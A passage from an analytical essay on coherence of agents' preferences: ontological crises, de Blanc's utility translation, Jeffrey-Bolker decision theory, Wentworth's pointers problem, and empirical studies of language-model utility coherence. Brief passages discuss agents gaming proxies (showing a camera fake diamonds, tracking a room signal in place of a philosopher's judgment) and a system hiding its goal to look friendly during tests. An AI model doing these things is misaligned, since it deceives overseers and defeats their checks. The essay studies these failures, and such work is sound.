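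Condensation handles concepts at several levels at once, but it doesn't answer the objection about parts. *Condensation and Relevance* explains that both theories assume agreement on some "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments, and derive agreement on more abstract concepts from that. A chemist with Whifnium has an instrument that other chemists lack, so that chemist and the others start from different given variables.

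### Evidence from neural networks

Comparing neural networks could, in principle, show whether different minds converge on the same variables. The critics complained in 2023 that nobody had run a major test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth said he had made some fairly simple checks on small image networks. Most of the relevant evidence comes from tests of a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the internal representations of neural networks become more alike as the networks become more capable. To test this, researchers give two networks the same items, such as photographs and their captions, and check whether items that one network represents as similar are also similar in the other.

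Later work found less agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, report that the usual measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have no more in common. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled items, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at similar distances.

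*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only neighborhoods converge. It finds that agreement also extends to the overall pattern of relations among items, but weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely. This doesn't count against natural latents, because the theorem guarantees only that one variable will be a function of the other. For example, a temperature above zero and its square determine each other, but 10, 20 and 30 degrees are evenly spaced while their squares, 100, 400 and 900, are not.

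A more serious problem is that researchers can recover little of the match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports a test with captioned photographs in which the correct partner of an item ranked behind 15% of the candidates on average, compared with 0.06% for CLIP, a model trained on matching pictures and text. The paper also notes that networks trained from different random starting points have measurably different representations.

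Even strong agreement between models would not show where their shared variables came from. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from observed convergence, partly because larger networks have more room for chance correlations. It allows the more modest reading that different models may approach a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. For networks trained on captioned photographs, the generating process includes the people who chose what to photograph and which words to use.

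## An agent that wants diamonds when its physics changes

Jaynes's chemist could learn about Whifnium and keep the same goal, because "work" means the same before and after the discovery. But a discovery can remove the terms in which an agent states its goal. *Ontology identification*, an article about specifying goals for AI systems, gives an openly unrealistic example. Programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics want an AI to make as much diamond as possible. They measure diamond by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and their AI treats carbon atoms as a basic kind of object. Suppose the AI then discovers protons and neutrons. Its new model has no basic object called carbon, so a utility function that counts such objects gives 0 to every state of the world and ranks all the AI's plans equally.

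The programmers could repair the goal by defining carbon as any atom with six protons, but they couldn't have written this definition in advance. The difficulty here is that we may not know what our universe ultimately consists of. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates this from the difficulty of finding diamonds inside the agent's model, which we might not know how to do even if we knew exactly what a diamond is. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* suggests that linking the goal to the model would plausibly remain the main difficulty even for a program with unlimited computing power that never had to reason about itself.

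The new definition also raises a question about carbon-14, which has six protons too but is radioactive. Half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The old model didn't distinguish it from ordinary carbon, so the old goal doesn't specify whether a carbon-14 diamond is worth as much as an ordinary one.

### A corridor with one more square

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent faces an ontological crisis when its utility function is defined over the states of one model and it comes to believe a different model. An agent that cared only about its own observations would avoid the crisis, since the possible observations stay the same whichever model it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders want changes in the world, and an agent may manipulate any signal that stands in for those changes. For example, an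 agent that wants to see diamonds can show its camera pictures of diamonds.

He instead translates the utility function. Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent then observes something that depends on the new state. The old and new models share the same actions and observations. De Blanc looks for two translations, φ from new states to old ones and φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones. A translation can be uncertain, so that one state corresponds to several others with different probabilities. A good pair lets each model stand in for the other:

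1. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the result back. This should come close to the new model's own prediction.
2. Translate a new state into the old model and predict what the agent will observe. This should also come close to the new model's prediction.
3. Both tests should work in the other direction too.

He measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and has a program search for the pair with the smallest total. The utility of a new state s′ is then the average utility of the old states s that it might correspond to:

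U₁(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) U₀(s)

He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The second row of this table shows the best translation from ten runs of the search. We can use it to calculate the new utilities for his agent and for two others with different goals.

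| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square it corresponds to | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the agent wanted old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if it wanted old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility if old squares 1 to 4 were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

De Blanc's agent still goes to the right end, as we would expect. The other two rows also look reasonable, but the 0.5 for the middle square is a compromise, because the agent's original preferences didn't cover a square between its second and third.

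The old model also predicts poorly from the middle square. An agent that moves right from there will reach square 4, but the translated prediction gives square 4 a probability of only 36% and square 5 about 50%. De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true of the old model's squares, which return to themselves at least 85% of the time. But the new model's middle square returns to itself only 28% of the time, because the old model has only four squares to represent the new model's five.

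De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if the two models divide time differently, or if the states are continuous. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) calls his paper a preliminary attempt and asks more generally when a model's answer will survive a change in its number of variables and which changes do harm.

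The method can also confuse two states that differ only in value. Suppose the old model contains a diamond and a perfect fake, which look alike and respond alike to everything the agent can do. If we swap them in both translations, every prediction stays equally good, so the search may choose the wrong match and give the fake the diamond's utility. Lewis's proof that behavior does little to determine a person's desires relied on the same kind of swap.

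### Coherent relative to which model

Suppose the diamond agent has a stone and pays $1 to swap it for a slightly larger one. It then learns nuclear physics, finds that the larger stone is mostly carbon-14, and pays $1 to swap back because it wants its diamonds to last. It now has its original stone and $2 less. If we describe outcomes only by which stone the agent has and how much money, no utility function that values money fits both swaps. But each swap was the best choice under the model the agent had at the time.

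Learning something can excuse a change of choice, as it did for Sen's guest, who stayed at home after hearing about the cocaine. But the guest could already imagine drugs in the house, while the agent's old model gave nuclear physics no probability, so the agent couldn't simply update its beliefs.

De Blanc's practical proposal would avoid this. The programmers would give the agent a probability for each of many models, write the utility function for one of them, and translate it to the others before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a single utility function over pairs of a model and a state. Each swap could maximize its expected utility given what it knew at the time, so the agent would be coherent relative to these pairs. But the proposal works only if the list of models includes the physics the agent later discovers.

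An agent can be coherent relative to pairs even if its translation is bad. Suppose φ matched the right end of the old corridor to the left end of the new one. The agent would walk right until it discovered the fifth square and then walk left, while still maximizing one utility function over pairs. We reject this translation because we think the agent wanted to stand at the right end, wherever that turned out to be. De Blanc likewise judges his own result by whether it agrees with our intuitions.

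We could instead describe both corridors only by whether the agent sees the left end, the right end or neither. This description fits both the old model and the new one, and relative to it the agent has always wanted the same thing. So if an agent's preferences are about something both models can describe, it may not need to translate the utility of each state.

### Preferences over events

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, builds a similar idea into the theory of preference in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, in which each possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and a computable function assigns it a number. On this view, an agent that cares about diamonds needs a utility function that can identify diamonds among quarks, and a new one whenever its theory of physics changes. Demski instead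 starts from what the agent can think about, which puts tables and quarks on an equal footing because the agent infers both from experience.

He uses the framework of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which preferences attach to events. An event here is anything that may or may not be true, such as "there are more than ten diamonds in the vault". If A and B are events, so are "A or B", "A and B" and "not A". We don't have to list the complete worlds in which an event happens. Suppose an event p can come about in several incompatible ways p₁, p₂ and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives Jeffrey's formula for its desirability:

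Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Each way of realizing p can itself be uncertain. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) gives the example of a swim with friends, whose value depends on how likely you are to get cramp. The value of swimming and getting cramp depends in turn on how likely you are to drown. A final outcome would have a value independent of probabilities, but no event in the framework does. Bolker's proof assumes that every event can be divided further, for instance by how some coin would land.

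Leonard Savage's version of the theory, by contrast, needs outcomes that specify everything that matters to the agent. If lemonade is better in hot weather, "I drink lemonade this weekend" isn't specific enough to be an outcome. In Jeffrey's version, it can be a single event. If lemonade is worth 8 on a hot weekend and 2 on a cold one, and the two are equally likely, the event is worth 5.

The condition that distinguishes Jeffrey's version is averaging. If p and q can't both be true, "p or q" must rank between them, or level with both if they rank equally. To see why, multiply each event's desirability by its probability, which gives what Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, calls its value. When we combine incompatible events, their values add up and so do their probabilities. Suppose the agent expects to get at most one diamond:

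- A diamond from the first mine has a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 10, so its value is 3.
- A diamond from the second mine has a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 6, so its value is 0.6.
- A diamond from either mine has a probability of 0.4 and a value of 3.6, so its desirability is 3.6 / 0.4 = 9.

An agent that ranked "a diamond from either mine" as if it were worth 12 would violate averaging. We can tell this without knowing what diamonds are made of, so averaging rules out some preferences even when we describe the world only in terms of diamonds and mines.

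Now let the agent learn nuclear physics. Suppose it gave a desirability of 10 to "there is a diamond in the vault", and now thinks that such a diamond would be ordinary with probability 0.9 and carbon-14 with probability 0.1. If it wants to keep the old value, averaging requires that

0.9 × Des(ordinary) + 0.1 × Des(carbon-14) = 10

The agent could value both kinds at 10, or ordinary diamonds at 11 and carbon-14 diamonds at 1, but it can't value them at 12 and 11. An agent can always keep its old values by giving both kinds the value it gave diamonds before it distinguished them. It can therefore be coherent about diamonds before it has any view about nuclei, and it can add a view later without contradicting itself.

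The diamond agent can use an average value as long as it can't tell the two kinds of diamond apart. Maurice couldn't use an average to excuse his circle of trips, because he knew which alternative he was turning down. Once a dealer offers the agent a choice between the two kinds, it needs a value for each, and its old value of 10 doesn't determine those values.

Demski also argues that an agent can handle some preferences over events that it couldn't compute as a function of complete histories. In his example, an agent gains 10 if it ever presses a certain button and loses 10 if it never does. If the button is never pressed, no program can determine the history's utility by reading finitely many days, because the press could still come later. But the agent can estimate its expected utility each day with a short calculation. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will never press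 the button, a 45% chance that it will press it on the first day, 22.5% on the second, and so on, halving each day. Its expected utility starts at 8, falls to about 0.6 after three days without a press, and falls to about −5.6 after five.

The framework takes its events from the agent. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) gives this as a main reason to prefer it to Savage's. The events should include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about its own choices, and leave out whatever it thinks impossible. An observer who knows only the agent's behavior still has to guess which events these are. If we allow events as detailed as complete histories, then for any policy we can again find a desirability function that makes it optimal.

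The framework also doesn't tell the agent which arrangements of protons, neutrons and electrons count as a diamond. "There is a diamond in the vault" keeps its value of 10, but the agent has to decide how likely it is to be true given a particular arrangement of particles. This moves the crisis from the agent's utilities to its beliefs. A critical review of Demski's essay calls the framework only a hint of a solution, because we would still need to say in what language the agent forms its propositions and how it revises their desirability as it learns.

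### Wanting the happiness of ghosts

People's values face the same difficulty. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that people mostly value latent variables in their own models of the world. We want other people, including the many we will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy, although we never observe their happiness directly. Some of the things we value may not exist, and Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

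A woman pays a medium $50 a month to keep her grandmother's ghost happy. This is a waste relative to her finances and the physical state of her house, but she is coherent relative to her own model of the world, because she thinks the money buys something she wants. On Grace's view, the second verdict is the relevant one, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has. But we can't use that verdict to check whether she is getting what she wants, because there is no ghost to be happy or unhappy.

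The pointers problem is to say what it means for variables in the world, or in another model, to correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and to find which ones do, if any. Wentworth describes a dilemma for an AI system that wants to help the woman. It will make bad predictions if it uses her model, but her goal may not be defined in a better one.

De Blanc's method would always return an answer, because it must match every new state to some mixture of old ones. Suppose the woman thinks the ghost makes the stairs creak when it is unhappy. In the new model, a loose board causes the creaking. The best translation would match a loose board to an unhappy ghost and a firm board to a happy one, and a system that used it would spend her $50 on fixing the board. Its choices would be coherent, but she might say she had never cared about the stairs.

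Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds, including one where a genocide is taking place in a distant country. If no picture shows the genocide, the person ranks that world no lower than a peaceful one. If some pictures show mass graves in the news and the person ranks those worlds low, the system may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

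### A system whose concepts are not ours

So far the human's model has been the faulty one, but a capable system might have an accurate model whose concepts we couldn't recognize. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to use concepts fundamentally alien to ours, "at least in the places which matter".

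This would affect how we judge coherence, as the example of the gem dealer shows. Suppose a system has learned a concept, K, that covers natural diamonds and certain glass beads but not laboratory-grown diamonds, and it always prefers things that are K. It takes a natural diamond over an ordinary glass bead, but it takes a bead that K covers over a laboratory diamond. If we describe the outcomes as "diamond" and "glass", the system looks as incoherent as Blake did in terms of green and blue. An observer might conclude that it has no goals, even though it reliably pursues K.

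Commenters on Wentworth's essay consider a more extreme system that models everything as quantum fields. Its trainers reward it for matching the judgments of a human philosopher. It might succeed by tracking something that correlates with those judgments, such as sound waves in one part of the room or the contents of one computer's memory. Once the philosopher leaves, this quantity has nothing to do with philosophy, and nobody is there to correct the system. Its behavior would seem incoherent in our terms, although it would be maximizing the same function as before.

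One participant objected that to predict a philosopher's writing, the system would have to extract opinions from its simulation of the philosopher, so training should make it good at this. The reply was that the ability to work out what a human would say doesn't determine what the system's own goal refers to, because that goal is expressed in the system's terms.

Wentworth answers the general worry by arguing that some concepts correspond to patterns in the world. *The Pointers Problem* uses trees as an example. Even an alien with a radically different model could notice that examining one tree tells it about others, and this predictive power doesn't depend on anyone's model. Diamonds may be an even better example. A small chip is enough to identify the crystal, and the crystal structure explains why all the chips are equally hard. Suppose the crystal structure is a natural latent over the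 chips. Then, by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, even a model in terms of quantum fields would contain variables that determine the crystal structure, as long as that model meets the theorem's conditions. In that case, an agent could keep its concept of diamond when its physics changes.

This reply works less well for other concepts. No pattern of this kind corresponds to the woman's ghost, and it is unclear whether one corresponds to an outcome that people would accept after long reflection. Very capable systems might also share concepts with one another that people don't use. And having a concept of diamond doesn't make a system want diamonds. For example, the system that collects K could know which of its stones are diamonds. One reply to Wentworth's essay suggests that the disagreement is probably more about what a system wants than about which concepts it has. Even if one of the system's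 concepts during training matches the builders' goal well, current machine learning may not let the builders reliably make the system pursue it.

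## Language models asked which outcome they prefer

A system that models everything as quantum fields might not be able to describe its goals in terms we would recognize. But language models answer in ordinary sentences, so researchers can ask them to compare outcomes and check whether a single utility function fits the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that more capable models have more coherent values.

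The researchers used 500 sentences as outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as observations about the world, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each prompt ten times, swapped the order of the two outcomes, and combined the answers into a probability that the model picks one over the other.

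They then fitted a random-utility model, which allows for inconsistent answers by letting an outcome's utility vary from one question to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose that a car has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The language model should then choose the car with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time.

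Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the fit has only 1,000 parameters, so it can fail to match the model's answers. The researchers also tested the fit on answers they had held back, and its accuracy on these rose with the size of the language model. The largest models gave circular answers for fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes, compared with 25% for random answers.

A ranking can pass these tests whatever it is about. Sorting the sentences by how cheerful they sound, for example, would never produce a cycle. Two further tests depend more on what the sentences mean. In more capable models, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 election was closer to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances, as Jeffrey's averaging condition requires. These models also valued a situation according to what it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared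 when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

### Which prompts ask the same question

At the level of tokens, as we saw, any deterministic model counts as coherent. To get a verdict with some content, Mazeika and colleagues had to decide which texts describe the same outcome. They treated a pair of sentences as the same choice in either order. They also checked whether the fitted utilities stayed the same under five kinds of change:

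- translation into six other languages;
- changes to capitalization, punctuation and spacing, or added typing errors;
- different wordings of the question, such as asking which option the model would select;
- different labels, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2 in place of A and B;
- a long software engineering task placed before the question.

The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models, correlated strongly across all five versions of the prompt. But when outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact, a strong correlation is little evidence that close comparisons stay the same across versions. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each version of the prompt adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each utility. The correlation between two versions would be 0.96, but two outcomes whose true utilities differ by 0.1 would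 be ranked in opposite orders 46% of the time.

None of the five changes describes one event in two ways that stress different things, as the disease problem does with lives saved and deaths. So the checks support treating different translations and labels as equivalent, but they don't test description invariance where people most often violate it.

The effect of option order is harder to dismiss. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled "A". At $10,000 it always took the money, and at $1,000 it always took the car, in either order. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model indifferent between two outcomes answers "A" in both orders because it has to pick one. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 choice, and the fitted utilities then predict the model's other answers much better.

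*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) interprets the same behavior in the opposite way. It compares 30 models' choices between earlier and later rewards. If a choice flips when the order or the labels change, the paper counts it as a response to surface form, not a preference. In some cases, fewer than 10% of answers stayed the same when the order changed.

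The car example is better explained by indifference than by surface form alone, because the model's answer changed once the amount of money changed enough. But it doesn't distinguish indifference from a gap like the one between pepperoni and anchovy. Offering $3,100 might distinguish them, since an indifferent model should take it. Averaging the two orders gives 50–50 in either case, so the average can't reveal a gap.

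### Adding a neutral answer

A forced choice also makes preferences look complete, because the model has no way to decline. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from their fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a rating scale. The model favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score.

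If we take the neutral answers as GPT-4o's preferences, only a constant utility function over countries fits, and our definition of coherence doesn't apply. If we take the forced answers instead, GPT-4o has an alarming ranking of countries. A model that valued all lives equally might still lean one way when forced to break a tie, but it should prefer saving ten people to saving one, so tie-breaking can't explain a rate of ten to one. However, that rate comes from curves fitted to many choices, while Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, so their result doesn't test it directly. The model may also have learned to answer neutrally when nationality comes up. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may deny such a preference if asked outright.

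In the rest of their 2025 critique, Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the number of an answer instead of its text, often moved the responses by more than the typical difference between countries. They also asked models to compare cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models were asked to give reasons before the rating, the results changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

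These findings are compatible with the strong correlations in *Utility Engineering*. A model may reliably prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact yet have no stable view on which of two competent cover letters is better. If so, a high average coherence score depends on how many easy comparisons the researchers include.

Newer models often decline to choose when they can. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer that they had no preference or that it depends. The share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% when the models stated their preferences. The study drops these answers before ranking a model's values, because too many ties would make the ranking useless for comparing stated values with behavior. Dropping them may be sensible for that comparison, but the ranking then covers only the questions on which the model chose an option.

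### Small improvements and new settings

Models from 2026 still do well on the original kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) fits utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, in four domains: religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predict 94.4% of held-back answers on average and 88.9% in the worst case. This is the strongest recent evidence that a single ranking describes a model's forced choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for several rankings instead, which would mean that a single ranking's errors are not all noise.

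Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, test the same kind of model with closer comparisons. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. A ladder about a new drug might run from easing the symptoms of a disease to curing it. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers the drug to a pet parrot, it should also prefer a better drug to the parrot. The seven results for a ladder and a fixed statement pass if the model never chooses a higher step less often than a lower one.

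| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini, so coherence did not rise steadily with size. Reasoning before answering mattered more than size. The test is strict because one small dip in six steps means failure. If dips were independent and equally likely at each step, a pass rate of 74.3% would mean a dip at about 5% of steps, and 25.3% would mean a dip at about 20%. These figures measure something different from the low rate of cycles in the 2025 study, because random triples mostly contain outcomes that are far apart, while neighboring steps of a ladder are close together.

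The ladders also depend on someone's view of what makes an outcome better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, people revised some, and GPT-5.5 helped Ajayi and colleagues select 100 of the 146. A model that consistently chose outcomes with less of some property would fail even though a utility function fit its choices. As a check, the researchers also asked each model to compare the steps of a ladder directly with one another.

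Changing the setting causes a different kind of reversal. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) fits separate utilities for each deployment context, using 50 outcomes involving money, animals, human lives and other matters, and reports that the context reshapes preferences and values. By the refinement lemma, we can restore coherence by adding the context to each outcome, as with the creature that values red balls more on Tuesdays, but we would then no longer be describing values that the model keeps across deployments.

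The best evidence of consistency across settings concerns beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a single hidden belief from some of a model's responses and uses it to predict others, such as decisions from answers about probabilities. For highly capable models, the inferred belief explains 60% to 90% of the variation in three domains, and the more capable models need less information about each setting. Acting on stable beliefs is part of maximizing expected utility, but it doesn't show that the model's goals are equally stable.

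### Choices with consequences

A model that ranks sentences consistently may not act on the ranking. In the 2025 study, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility to over 60% of open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses the fitted rankings in experiments on behavior and finds a gap between the utilities and what the models do. So a model can count as coherent at the level of stated outcomes even if we can't use its ranking to motivate it.

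*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) is closer to observing a shopper's purchases, because its twenty models have to perform the tasks they choose. All twenty showed similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. This is evidence at the level of actions, although doing a chosen task is still a short-term outcome.

We could ask Maurice which differences between his options mattered to him, but asking a language model seems less informative. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's answers about itself predict its behavior with a score of +0.24, while other models' answers about themselves predict that behavior with a score of +0.35. A model's answers also fit its own behavior only slightly better than they fit other models' behavior. Models seem to have learned how AI systems in general behave. So we can't take the variables from the agent just by asking it for them.

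### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Some researchers measure coherence without fitting any preferences. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a research program of the AI company Anthropic, ask whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They split the error into two parts:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error over the same questions.

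Suppose that we put a question with three options to a model ten times, and it answers A six times and B four times. We can write an answer of A as (1, 0, 0) and an answer of B as (0, 1, 0), so the average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0). If A is right, we get:

1. The squared distance from the average to the right answer is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. This is the squared bias.
2. Each answer of A lies 0.32 from the average in squared distance, and each answer of B lies 0.72 from it. The variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48.
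3. The error is 0.80, so error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60.

Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on logarithms, and report similar results with squared distances. Both versions depend on which answer we treat as right:

| Right answer | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence (squared distance) | Error-incoherence (logarithms, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
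| B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| C | 1.52 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The model gave the same ten answers in every row. Hägele and colleagues state that bias is defined only relative to a target, and they chose tasks with clear targets. For multiple-choice questions, the target is the correct option. For programming tasks, it is a program that passes every test, so two very different programs that fail the same test count as the same error. They had no target for open-ended safety questions, so they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning.

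Error-incoherence rose as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all from 2025, reasoned longer or took more actions. Even among responses to the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They think this suggests that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

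Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, as the formula predicts. In our example, averaging ten answers at a time lowers the variance from 0.48 to 0.048 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.13. So our verdict on a model can change when we judge averaged answers instead of single ones.

Part of the result on size may come from the formula. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that when each sample is a single answer, the logarithmic version counts nearly all the error as variance whenever the most common answer is right, no matter how rarely the model gives a different one. Suppose our model improves from 40% right to 60% right on this question, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. Its error-incoherence rises from about 0.67 to 1. In the re-measurement, the original measure is higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest, but four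 alternative measures fall from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

### Lack of ability and lack of purpose

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the main published criticism, argues that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. In the imitation experiment, the small models got stuck because they couldn't follow the path, and this counted as bias, though nobody would say they were pursuing another goal. By this definition, a rock is perfectly coherent, and so is a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever fails, but it is almost completely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance.

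One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure better. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" but still draws the conclusion about industrial accidents, which depends on the link between consistent errors and goals.

A participant in the discussion defended that link, arguing that a capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it and so would fail in the same way each time. Scattered failures would therefore be some evidence against such a goal. The critic answered that a system hiding its goal would look friendly during the test. Such a system gives the right answers, so under the formula it has no bias relative to the test's target, however consistently it pursues something else. I think the defense works for systems that don't try to look good on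 the test, but that the results are only weak evidence about systems that do.

Another participant pointed out that randomizing is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player picks each move a third of the time. If we treat any single move as the right answer, half of the player's squared error is variance, so it looks incoherent. If we instead judge the player by whether an opponent can beat it in the long run, it makes no error.

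The idea behind the paper comes from a 2023 survey by one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, of 14 scientists he knew. Some listed 60 entities, including animals, people, organizations and AI models. Others each ranked the list by either intelligence or coherence, not both. In each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The judges agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence.

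Judges of coherence may have been answering different questions. Sohl-Dickstein described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A commenter on the 2026 paper argues that the first two make people think of simple, specific goals, which is why a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. The third concerns parts that work against each other, as when someone keeps making the same commitment and abandoning it. An agent with many complicated goals could do badly on the first two and well on the third.

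Sohl-Dickstein also raises a problem with the judges' own variables. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand less of its behavior.
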